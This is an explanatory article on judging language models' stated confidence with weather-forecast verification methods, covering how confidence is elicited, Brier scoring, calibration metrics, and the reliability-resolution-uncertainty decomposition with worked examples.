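# Judging Language Models' Stated Confidence with Forecast Verification Methods

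## What it means to verify a stated confidence

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists have worked on it for more than a century, and many of their methods deal with probability forecasts, such as "70% chance of rain". Those methods require only a number between 0 and 1 and an event that either occurs or doesn't, so they can also be used on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can append "70% sure" to an answer, and researchers can compute similar figures from the probabilities inside the model. *Stated confidence* means any probability that a model's answer is correct or that an event will occur, whether the model reports it or someone reads it from the model's outputs.

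A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday and the day stays dry. The forecast was not wrong, because it left a 30% chance of dry weather. Rain would not have shown that 70% was right either, since forecasts of 40% and 95% also allow for rain. Similarly, when a language model answers a chemistry question and adds that it is "70% sure", that confidence is consistent with the answer being either correct or incorrect. The verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group under the World Meteorological Organization, therefore verifies sets of probability forecasts and warns that a single one is hard to verify.

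A stated probability can be tested over a hundred cases. If a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on a hundred separate days, rain should have fallen on about 70 of them, and chance alone will rarely push the count below 60 or above 80. Rain on only 45 of those days would be strong evidence against the forecaster. The same test works for a hundred answers marked "70% sure", even if they concern subjects as different as rivers, tax law and organic chemistry. A forecaster or model is *calibrated* when, at every stated probability, the proportion of forecast events that happen or answers that are correct matches that probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, write the condition as Pr(answer correct | stated probability = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

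The condition refers only to numbers and outcomes, so it can be tested without settling whether the model's number reflects anything like a belief. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy the condition by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

### Four confidence signals

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software selects a token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model therefore computes probabilities whenever it produces text, whether or not anyone asks about its confidence.

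*Verbalized confidence* is confidence the model writes out in text, as a number ("61%") or a phrase ("medium confidence"). The model generates it the same way as the rest of the answer, so it need not match the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

*Token-level confidence* comes directly from those probabilities. If a model answers "Paris" with a single token of probability 0.8, its token-level confidence is 0.8. For longer answers, researchers multiply the token probabilities, usually with a correction for length. These probabilities apply to a particular wording, so, as Lin and colleagues observe, a claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in each of them even when the model would almost always assert the claim in some form. A false claim can also have high token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate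 milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before. Researchers can get around the problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading off the probability of the token "True", which *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls P(True).

*Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated answers to one question that agree. Xiong and colleagues compute it by drawing M further answers and taking the fraction that match the original one. If the original answer is "Canberra" and seven of ten further samples are also "Canberra", the agreement is 0.7. Matching answers may be worded differently, so in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used a second language model to judge whether answers matched. Agreement can be perfect even when the answer is wrong, because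 a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes text. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, and fit the classifier to predict whether the model's answer is correct. A probe can make this prediction before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained an added output of this type to estimate P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly.

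The evidence suggests that these signals are not interchangeable, though researchers have often treated them as if they were. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three of them in five small open models of the Qwen2.5 family. Verbalized confidence had almost no rank correlation with either sampling agreement or the probes (0.086 when pooled). Sampling agreement and the probes agreed moderately in most settings, partly because these probes were trained to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar split in two families of reasoning models. A probe's probabilities matched the observed frequencies almost exactly, while the models' written confidence was systematically too high. Calling a model "well calibrated" therefore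 means little without specifying the signal.

### Two kinds of claim

A stated confidence can be the probability that an answer is correct or the probability that an event will happen. For a yes/no question about the future, either can be converted into the other, since answering "no" with 80% confidence means giving the event a 20% probability. For an open question, such as who wrote a certain novel, the stated confidence can only be the probability that the answer is correct.

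Forecasts and models' answers differ in where the outcome comes from. An answer to a factual question is already right or wrong when the model gives it, and a grader checks it against an answer key. Graders can make mistakes. When Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatically graded answers, they agreed with 195 of the grades. In the other five, the grader had rejected correct mathematics because of its formatting. Rejecting correct answers lowers the measured accuracy and makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

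To check a model's stated confidence about a future event, the tester has to wait for the outcome. Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, are a convenient source of such questions because they come with dates and rules for settling the result. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) scores models on market questions and compares two models only on the questions for which both gave a forecast. Otherwise, one model could score better just because its questions were easier.

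### Scoring the pairs

In both cases the tester collects a list of *forecast-outcome pairs*. Each pair holds a stated probability p and an outcome o, coded 1 if the event occurred (or the answer was correct) and 0 if not. Because rain forecasts and trivia answers produce data in the same form, a method from one field can be used in the other.

The first thing to compute from the list is the *base rate*, the overall frequency of the event in the test set. Meteorologists call the long-run version climatology. If a model answers 70% of the test questions correctly, anyone can attach "70%" to every answer and be calibrated on that set without knowing anything about the individual questions. An extreme base rate also makes good results easy to get. An older copy of the same verification guide, on the site of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, mentions the forecast of clear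 skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little value.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

| Stated confidence | Answer | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | correct (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
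| 0.7 | correct (1) | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 0.8 | wrong (0) | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

The sum is 0.74, mostly from the one confident mistake, and the Brier score is about 0.247. On this tiny set, the model did slightly better than if it had stated 0.5 every time (0.25), but worse than if it had always stated the base rate of two thirds (0.222).

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q and announces p. With probability q it rains and the penalty is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it stays dry and the penalty is p². The expected penalty works out as

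q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, and would do best to exaggerate.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, as with the Brier score. The rule encourages honest reports only from a forecaster that is rewarded for its score, so for a model that nobody has trained on the Brier score, the score is just a measurement.

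Machine learning papers more often report two other numbers. One is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. ECE measures only calibration. Tian and colleagues note that a system that guesses at random between two options and states 50% confidence each time has a perfect ECE. As that example suggests, ECE is also not a proper scoring rule.

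*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of a model's stated confidences would leave its AUROC unchanged but could ruin its calibration.

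Two hypothetical models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. The first attaches 70% confidence to every answer. The second attaches 90% to 600 answers, of which 540 are correct, and 40% to the other 400, of which 160 are correct. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the first has an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.21, while the second has an AUROC of about 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.15. The Brier scores differ because they depend on how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as on calibration. Splitting the score exactly into reliability, resolution and uncertainty shows how much each contributes.

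### From rain forecasts to chatbots

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to stop forecasters from gaming their scores. Under the scoring systems of the day, a forecaster could often score better by studying the formula than by studying the weather, and might then forecast something other than what he thought would happen. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gave only probabilities of zero or one, without the skill to justify them, was "fooling nobody but himself" under the new score.

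Brier worked through ten real rain forecasts, three of which were followed by rain. They scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%. (The original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice those of the modern version.) The Bureau's short-range forecast development section had already tried the score for some months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. It met some criticism, which Brier attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence. Brier also anticipated later work by warning that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, because one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

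Allan Murphy made that remark precise in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which divides the Brier score into the three terms that verification still uses. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper scoring rules became a general method for assessing probability forecasts in the 1970s, used in economics and psychology as well as meteorology. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the decomposition to events with more than two possible outcomes.

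Researchers began to ask language models for their confidence in 2022. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest. Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach a confidence to its answers on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, its Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence, taken from the training questions (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the two scores were about equal. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, lost its calibration on unfamiliar kinds of task.

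The 2023 studies tested commercial chatbots, which often hid their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a number. On trivia questions, GPT-4's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for a confidence estimated from ten repeated answers. Xiong and colleagues, however, found that verbalized confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that accuracy was well below it. The findings are compatible, because verbalized confidence can be better calibrated than the alternatives Tian's group tested and still be well above accuracy.

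### The overseer's question

Most of this work aims to help an *overseer*, a person who is responsible for what a model produces, decide which answers to accept without review, since they cannot check everything. Tian and colleagues propose passing the least confident answers to a human expert. Kadavath and colleagues tested a filter that kept only answers with P(True) above 0.5, and found higher accuracy among the answers it kept.

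The first of the two models above gives every answer 70% confidence, so the overseer cannot use its stated confidence as such a filter. Even though that confidence is perfectly calibrated, the overseer must review all 1,000 answers or let 300 errors through. With the second model, the overseer can accept the 600 answers marked 90% and review the other 400, which lets 60 errors through. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm an error does compared with the effort of a review. The figure of 60 holds for new questions only if they resemble the ones in the test.

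## How a confidence number is obtained from a model

A weather service issues its rain forecast as a number, but a language model usually gives no confidence unless asked. Its token probabilities become a confidence only after someone decides which ones to read and how to combine them. The *elicitation protocol* is the complete set of such decisions, including the prompt, the response scale, when to ask about confidence, and the code that converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

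### Asking for a number

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt that Tian and colleagues wrote in 2023. It asks the model for a guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is right, on two lines labelled "Guess:" and "Probability:". Other researchers ask for an integer from 0 to 100 and divide it by 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tell the model that 0 means "no confidence at all" and 100 means "absolute certainty". Dividing by 100 treats "no confidence at all" as a probability of zero, although a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) is clearer because it defines 0 as almost no chance that the answer is correct.

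A scale can also consist of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each shown with a probability range. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used seven, from "very low" to "very high", and later assigned them equally spaced values, so that "high" became 0.83. Some of the measured error may then come from the assigned values rather than the model's choice of phrase. For one model, Llama 3.1 70B, they found an ECE of 0.45 with phrases, 0.41 with percentages and 0.11 with P(True), the probability of the token "True" when the model judges an answer. All three figures come from the same multiple-choice questions, with the model rating every option.

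A tester can also let the model choose between answering and passing instead of rating its confidence on a scale. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and a pass earns 0. With a probability p of being correct, answering has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 0.75. If the model maximizes its expected score, an answer implies a confidence above 75% and a pass implies one below it. Repeating the question with other penalties narrows the range. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also uses two options. The model lists the steps of its solution that could be wrong, then outputs one of two markers, depending on whether the answer is more likely correct than not. The probability of the "high confidence" marker can serve as a graded confidence score.

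A model can be asked for its confidence before it answers, when it can only estimate its chance of success on the question, or afterwards, when it can rate a particular answer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models, with 1,800 questions each on factual recall, mathematics and logic. Confidence stated after the answer was usually better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gains were modest, and the largest came in mathematics, where working through a problem can show how hard it is. On logic questions, however, the two commercial models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when stated before answering.

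If the answer and the confidence come in a single reply, their order matters, because each token depends only on the text before it. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated grading, numbers the output fields so that the model writes its grade and justification before its confidence. If the confidence comes in a separate request, the tester has to show the model its answer again, and how the answer is presented affects the confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answers were presented as the model's own, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases.

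Finally, a program has to extract the number from the reply. Kim and Kang's program takes the number after "Probability:" or, if the label is missing, the first standalone number between 0 and 1. It used this fallback for 331 of 19,604 replies. Replies that lack a usable answer or number are left out of the test, and they may differ from the rest. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, about 10% of one model's replies were left out, often because a long answer used up the token limit before the probability line. When Kim and Kang switched to a 0–100 scale and accepted only labelled numbers, they lost 74% of the replies from another model, Llama-3-8B. Dai and Wang found in pilot runs that when the prompt didn't require an integer, about 8% of replies contained a range such as "85–90" or a non-integer.

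### Why the replies bunch at round values

Models use few of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68%, but only 79% of those answers were correct. Small models can be more extreme. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time if the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

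One possible reason is that the models distinguish only a few levels of confidence. Another is that they write certain numbers more readily than others, whatever the confidence. To distinguish these explanations, Dai and Wang used unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, a confidence of 95% converts to 69, but GPT-5.2 still wrote multiples of five in 77% of its replies, compared with 94% on the usual scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, where only 7 of the 36 integers are multiples of five, the share was 58%. Some replies fell outside the limits of the scale, and for the smallest of the six models, 21% were clearly outside the 3–38 range.

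The token probabilities show the same preference for round numbers. In the two open models that Dai and Wang examined, over 92% of the probability among the leading candidates for the confidence token was on multiples of five. The preference persisted on a scale from 0 to 20, though the share fell to between 67% and 70%. Dai and Wang attribute it to the frequency of round numbers in training text, but their experiments do not test the cause.

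They recommend the 0–20 scale, which lowered ECE in all six models (for GPT-5.2, from 0.08 to 0.05). But a coarser scale is not always better. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tried a scale from 0 to 9 on the open model Qwen3-32B in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. The share of replies using the five most common values rose from 92% to 99%, and the confidence remained about as useful for choosing which answers to reject.

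### Reading a number from token probabilities

Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" with "Mary Shelley", which consists of two tokens. The model assigns "Mary" a probability of 0.75 and, after "Mary", assigns "Shelley" a probability of 0.96. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two, 0.72. Some of the remaining 0.28 may belong to equally correct answers, such as "Shelley" or "The author is Mary Shelley".

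Products shrink as answers get longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of only 0.60. *Length normalization* corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the n token probabilities:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95 for the ten tokens and √0.72, or about 0.85, for "Mary Shelley". It does not fall just because an answer is long, but it is not the probability of any event, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match the frequency of correct answers.

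To calculate P(True), testers usually divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which leaves out other tokens. If "True" gets 0.90 and "False" gets 0.06, P(True) is 0.90 / 0.96, or about 0.94.

Token probabilities can also refine a verbalized number. When a model writes "95", it has assigned probabilities to other digits too, and Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to compute an average:

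Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9.

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, the first sum is 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) = 87. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the second sum is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, so the digit-weighted confidence is 91%. The formula treats the digits as independent, although the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit. An exact calculation would need a separate run for each possible tens digit.

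| Readout for "Mary Shelley" | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.75 × 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Length-normalized | √(0.75 × 0.96) | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.06) | 0.94 |
| Verbalized | the model writes "95" | 0.95 |
| Digit-weighted | (87 + 4) / 100 | 0.91 |

These invented figures could all come from the same model and the same answer. The answer is correct, so it contributes 0.078 to the Brier score if the whole-answer probability is used and 0.0025 if the verbalized number is used. In real models, the verbalized number is not simply a copy of the answer's probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations next to the answer explained variation in verbalized confidence that token probabilities did not.

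Answer tokens are especially hard to interpret when the model has reasoned in writing first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer already and the answer tokens only repeat it. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore discards them and computes confidence from the reasoning tokens alone. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that process images and text by having them reason and answer repeatedly with their earlier replies still in context. After a single round, the probability of a model's answer was close to 1. On one set of questions about images, wrong answers also tended to have higher probabilities when the reasoning mentioned them more often.

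Some providers do not release token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues could not get them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service, which left only verbalized confidence and repeated sampling for that model.

### What a handful of values costs

Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the practical effect of bunching on four classification tasks with between 872 and 8,604 test items. On the smallest task, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values, and it stated exactly 95% in more than half of its replies.

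Someone who rejects answers below a confidence threshold then has few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of the answers left an accuracy of 97.9% among the rest. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%. Digit-weighted confidence took 630 different values on the same task, and rejecting 28.1% of the answers was enough to reach 98%.

Bunching can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and use the area under the curve as a score. If many answers share one confidence, a threshold keeps or rejects them together, so the curve should move in steps, but much published code joins the points with straight lines. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when no answers are left, and a straight line to that point gives a method credit for separating answers it gave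 the same confidence. Agreement among four sampled answers scored best of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, but worst with steps, at 0.683.

Averaged over the four tasks, digit weighting raised this area from 0.713 with plain verbalized confidence to 0.736. ECE hardly changed, going from 0.235 to 0.234. The method therefore made the values finer and somewhat more useful for choosing which answers to reject, but left the model as overconfident as before.

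### The text around the answer

The probability of an answer also depends on what precedes it. Kim and Kang measured this across all 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. They kept each answer, its verbalized confidence and its grade fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalized probability in different contexts. One context was the bare question followed by "Answer:". Another was the original prompt that had produced the answer by asking for a guess and a probability.

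The average token-level confidence in the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 in the original prompt. The ranking of the answers by token-level confidence also changed, and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The verbalized confidence was the same in both cases, so its AUROC stayed at 0.70. A tester who used the bare question would therefore conclude that verbalized confidence separates right from wrong answers better than token-level confidence does, but would usually conclude the opposite after using the original prompt. On average, the change of context moved the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.287, almost the size of the difference after the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, it clearly reversed which signal had the better ECE.

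Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to reply with only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of token-level confidence from 0.55 to 0.72 when added to the question. Also asking for a probability had little further effect. The instruction probably helped because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes any short answer improbable, whether or not it is right.

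Token-level confidence also depends on which answer string is scored. If a tester scores the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, average confidence with the original prompt drops from 0.73 to 0.27, and the test compares confidence in one string with the correctness of another. Verbalized confidence depends on wording too. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, Kim and Kang gave the model a correct answer and asked for the probability that it was right. The stated probability was 11 percentage points higher for the dataset's preferred form than for the first alternative form on the list, but only 7 points higher than for a plausible wrong answer, so the form of a correct answer affected the stated probability more than its correctness did.

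The method of combining token probabilities had less influence. Using only the first token instead of the geometric mean changed the difference in ECE by 0.05 to 0.06. Context mattered much less for most models when they picked a lettered option, since a letter leaves little room for alternative wording. In most of these tests, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave short answers without reasoning first. In four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the effect of context was at least as strong.

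### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A milder test is to reword the instructions while keeping their meaning. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 10 ways of obtaining confidence and 11 models, with 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. They used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence among prompts that led to equivalent answers. On science questions, it was 0.99 for verbalized confidence, 0.95 for P(True) and 0.94 for the probability of the answer string.

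These scores are high, but a model that wrote "95%" every time would score a perfect 1. Xia and colleagues therefore also sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On this sensitivity measure, where 0 means no extra difference, verbalized confidence scored 0.03, P(True) 0.18 and the string probability 0.17. Verbalized confidence thus depended mostly on the question and hardly on which answer the model had given. An estimator with this flaw can still do well on the usual metrics. In a simulation, one that used only the difficulty of each question reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

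The high robustness scores also don't contradict the much less stable results elsewhere. All ten instructions asked for only a concise answer, so none made the change that had the largest effect in Kim and Kang's experiment. Low variation also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. If nearly all the confidence numbers lie between 90 and 100, a change of a few points can reorder the answers. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.126 between verbalized confidence in two formats.

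A correction fitted to past results still depends on the protocol. Kim and Kang fitted a curve that converted the token-level confidences from the original prompt into observed frequencies, then applied it to the confidences read after the bare question. The corrected confidences had a Brier score of about 0.32, compared with 0.196 for a curve fitted to the bare-question confidences. Stating 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25. The model, questions and answers were the same, and only the text before the answer had changed. A verification result therefore applies only to a model used with a particular elicitation protocol, and anyone who changes the prompt, the scale or the readout has to verify the confidence again.

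## How the Brier score separates reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Once a tester has fixed an elicitation protocol and graded the answers, the Brier score condenses the results into one number. On its own, that number doesn't show what is wrong. A model can score badly because its confidence is too high throughout, and a simple correction would fix that. It can also score badly because its confidence is about the same for right and wrong answers, and then no correction of the numbers will help much. The identity that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates these causes:

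Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower values are better, despite the name. *Resolution* measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups of answers with different stated probabilities. Higher values are better, so the formula subtracts this term. *Uncertainty* depends only on the base rate.

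### A model that scores worse than a constant

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and attaches only two confidence values to its answers.

| Stated probability | Answers | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 180 | 0.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 |

The 420 correct answers at 0.9 each add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total penalty, and the 180 wrong ones each add 0.81. At 0.6, the 180 correct answers each add 0.16 and the 220 wrong ones each add 0.36. The total is 4.2 + 145.8 + 28.8 + 79.2 = 258, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives a Brier score of 0.258. More than half of the total comes from the 180 wrong answers at 0.9.

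If the model had stated the base rate of 0.6 for every answer, its score would have been 0.24, which is better than its actual score. Its stated confidence was still informative, because answers marked 0.9 were correct 70% of the time and answers marked 0.6 only 45% of the time.

### Deriving the three terms

Murphy's own derivation was long. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter one, which compares three sets of forecasts for the same answers:

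- the issued forecasts p, which are the probabilities the model stated (0.9 and 0.6);
- the recalibrated forecasts q, which replace each stated probability with the observed frequency for it (0.70 and 0.45);
- the reference forecasts r, which give every answer the base rate (0.60).

Let B(p), B(q) and B(r) be their Brier scores. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

B(p) = [B(p) − B(q)] − [B(r) − B(q)] + B(r).

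This holds for any three numbers, since B(q) and B(r) cancel. Siegert proved that the three parts are exactly Murphy's terms. Reliability is how much recalibration would improve the score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate, and uncertainty is the base rate's score.

In the usual formulas, N is the number of answers and K is the number of different probabilities the model stated. P_k is the k-th of these probabilities, n_k is the number of answers that received it, and f_k is the fraction of those answers that were correct. ō is the base rate.

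Take one group of answers and suppose that someone assigns the same probability c to all of them. A fraction f_k of the answers is correct, with penalty (1 − c)², and the rest are wrong, with penalty c². The average penalty in the group is

f_k(1 − c)² + (1 − f_k)c² = (c − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k).

The algebra is the same as for a forecaster's expected penalty, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. The last part, f_k(1 − f_k), does not depend on c, so it cancels when we compare two choices of c. Setting c to P_k, f_k and ō gives the three average penalties:

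| Forecasts | c | Average penalty in group k |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | P_k | (P_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k) |
| Recalibrated | f_k | f_k(1 − f_k) |
| Base rate | ō | (ō − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k) |

Subtracting the recalibrated row from each of the others, and averaging over the groups with weights n_k/N, gives the first two terms. The third comes from treating the whole test set as one group, in which both c and the observed frequency equal ō:

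Reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)²

Resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − ō)²

Uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

For the 1,000 answers,

Reliability = 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.45)² = 0.024 + 0.009 = 0.033

Resolution = 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.60)² = 0.006 + 0.009 = 0.015

Uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

and 0.033 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.258, the score computed directly above. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.24 − 0.015 = 0.225.

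The same result also follows from variances. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, traces the first step to a 1963 paper by Sanders, who split the Brier score into reliability and the average variance of the outcomes within groups (0.225 in the example). By the law of total variance, this within-group variance equals the variance of all outcomes (0.24) minus the variance of the observed frequencies between groups (0.015), which is the resolution.

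Reliability, resolution and uncertainty combine to give the exact Brier score if all answers in a bin have the same stated probability, but not if a tester puts different probabilities into one bin.

### The two extremes

A model that always states the base rate has just one group, with P = f = ō. Its reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, here 0.24.

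At the other extreme, a model might state 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Its reliability term is again zero, but its resolution is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. This equals the uncertainty, which is the highest value resolution can take, so the Brier score is zero.

The uncertainty term is the Brier score of someone who knows only the base rate. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how unpredictable each case is, and it isn't a lower limit on the Brier score. It is the same for all forecasters of the same events. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), for instance, half of the test outcomes are positive, so the uncertainty is 0.25 for every model.

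### Reading the terms from a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of answers. The two are equal on the diagonal. For confidence in answers, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The diagram for the 1,000 answers has points at (0.9, 0.70) and (0.6, 0.45), both below the diagonal.

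Adding a horizontal line at the base rate, 0.60, shows resolution as well. The reliability formula squares each point's vertical distance from the diagonal, and the resolution formula squares its vertical distance from the horizontal line.

| Point | Share of answers | Distance from diagonal | Distance from base-rate line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.70) | 0.6 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| (0.6, 0.45) | 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

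The reliability term, 0.033, is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by each point's share of the answers. The resolution, 0.015, is the same weighted average for distances from the base-rate line. A diagram should also show how many answers each point represents, because a point far from the diagonal adds little to the reliability term if it represents only five of 1,000 answers.

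The diagram also shows which group causes the poor score. A group improves on the base rate only if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the base-rate line. At a stated probability of 0.9, the midpoint between the lines is 0.75, and the observed frequency of 0.70 is below it. This group adds 0.6 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.018, which is the whole difference between the model's score and the base rate's. The group at 0.6 adds nothing because its stated probability equals the base rate.

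### Skill scores

The *Brier skill score* expresses the comparison with the base rate as a single number:

BSS = 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and always forecasting the base rate gives 0. The model's stated confidence has a skill score of 1 − 0.258/0.24 = −0.075, which rises to 1 − 0.225/0.24 = +0.0625 after recalibration. In the second form of the equation, skill is positive only when resolution exceeds reliability. Before recalibration, the information in the model's confidence lowered the Brier score by 0.015, but overconfidence raised it by 0.033.

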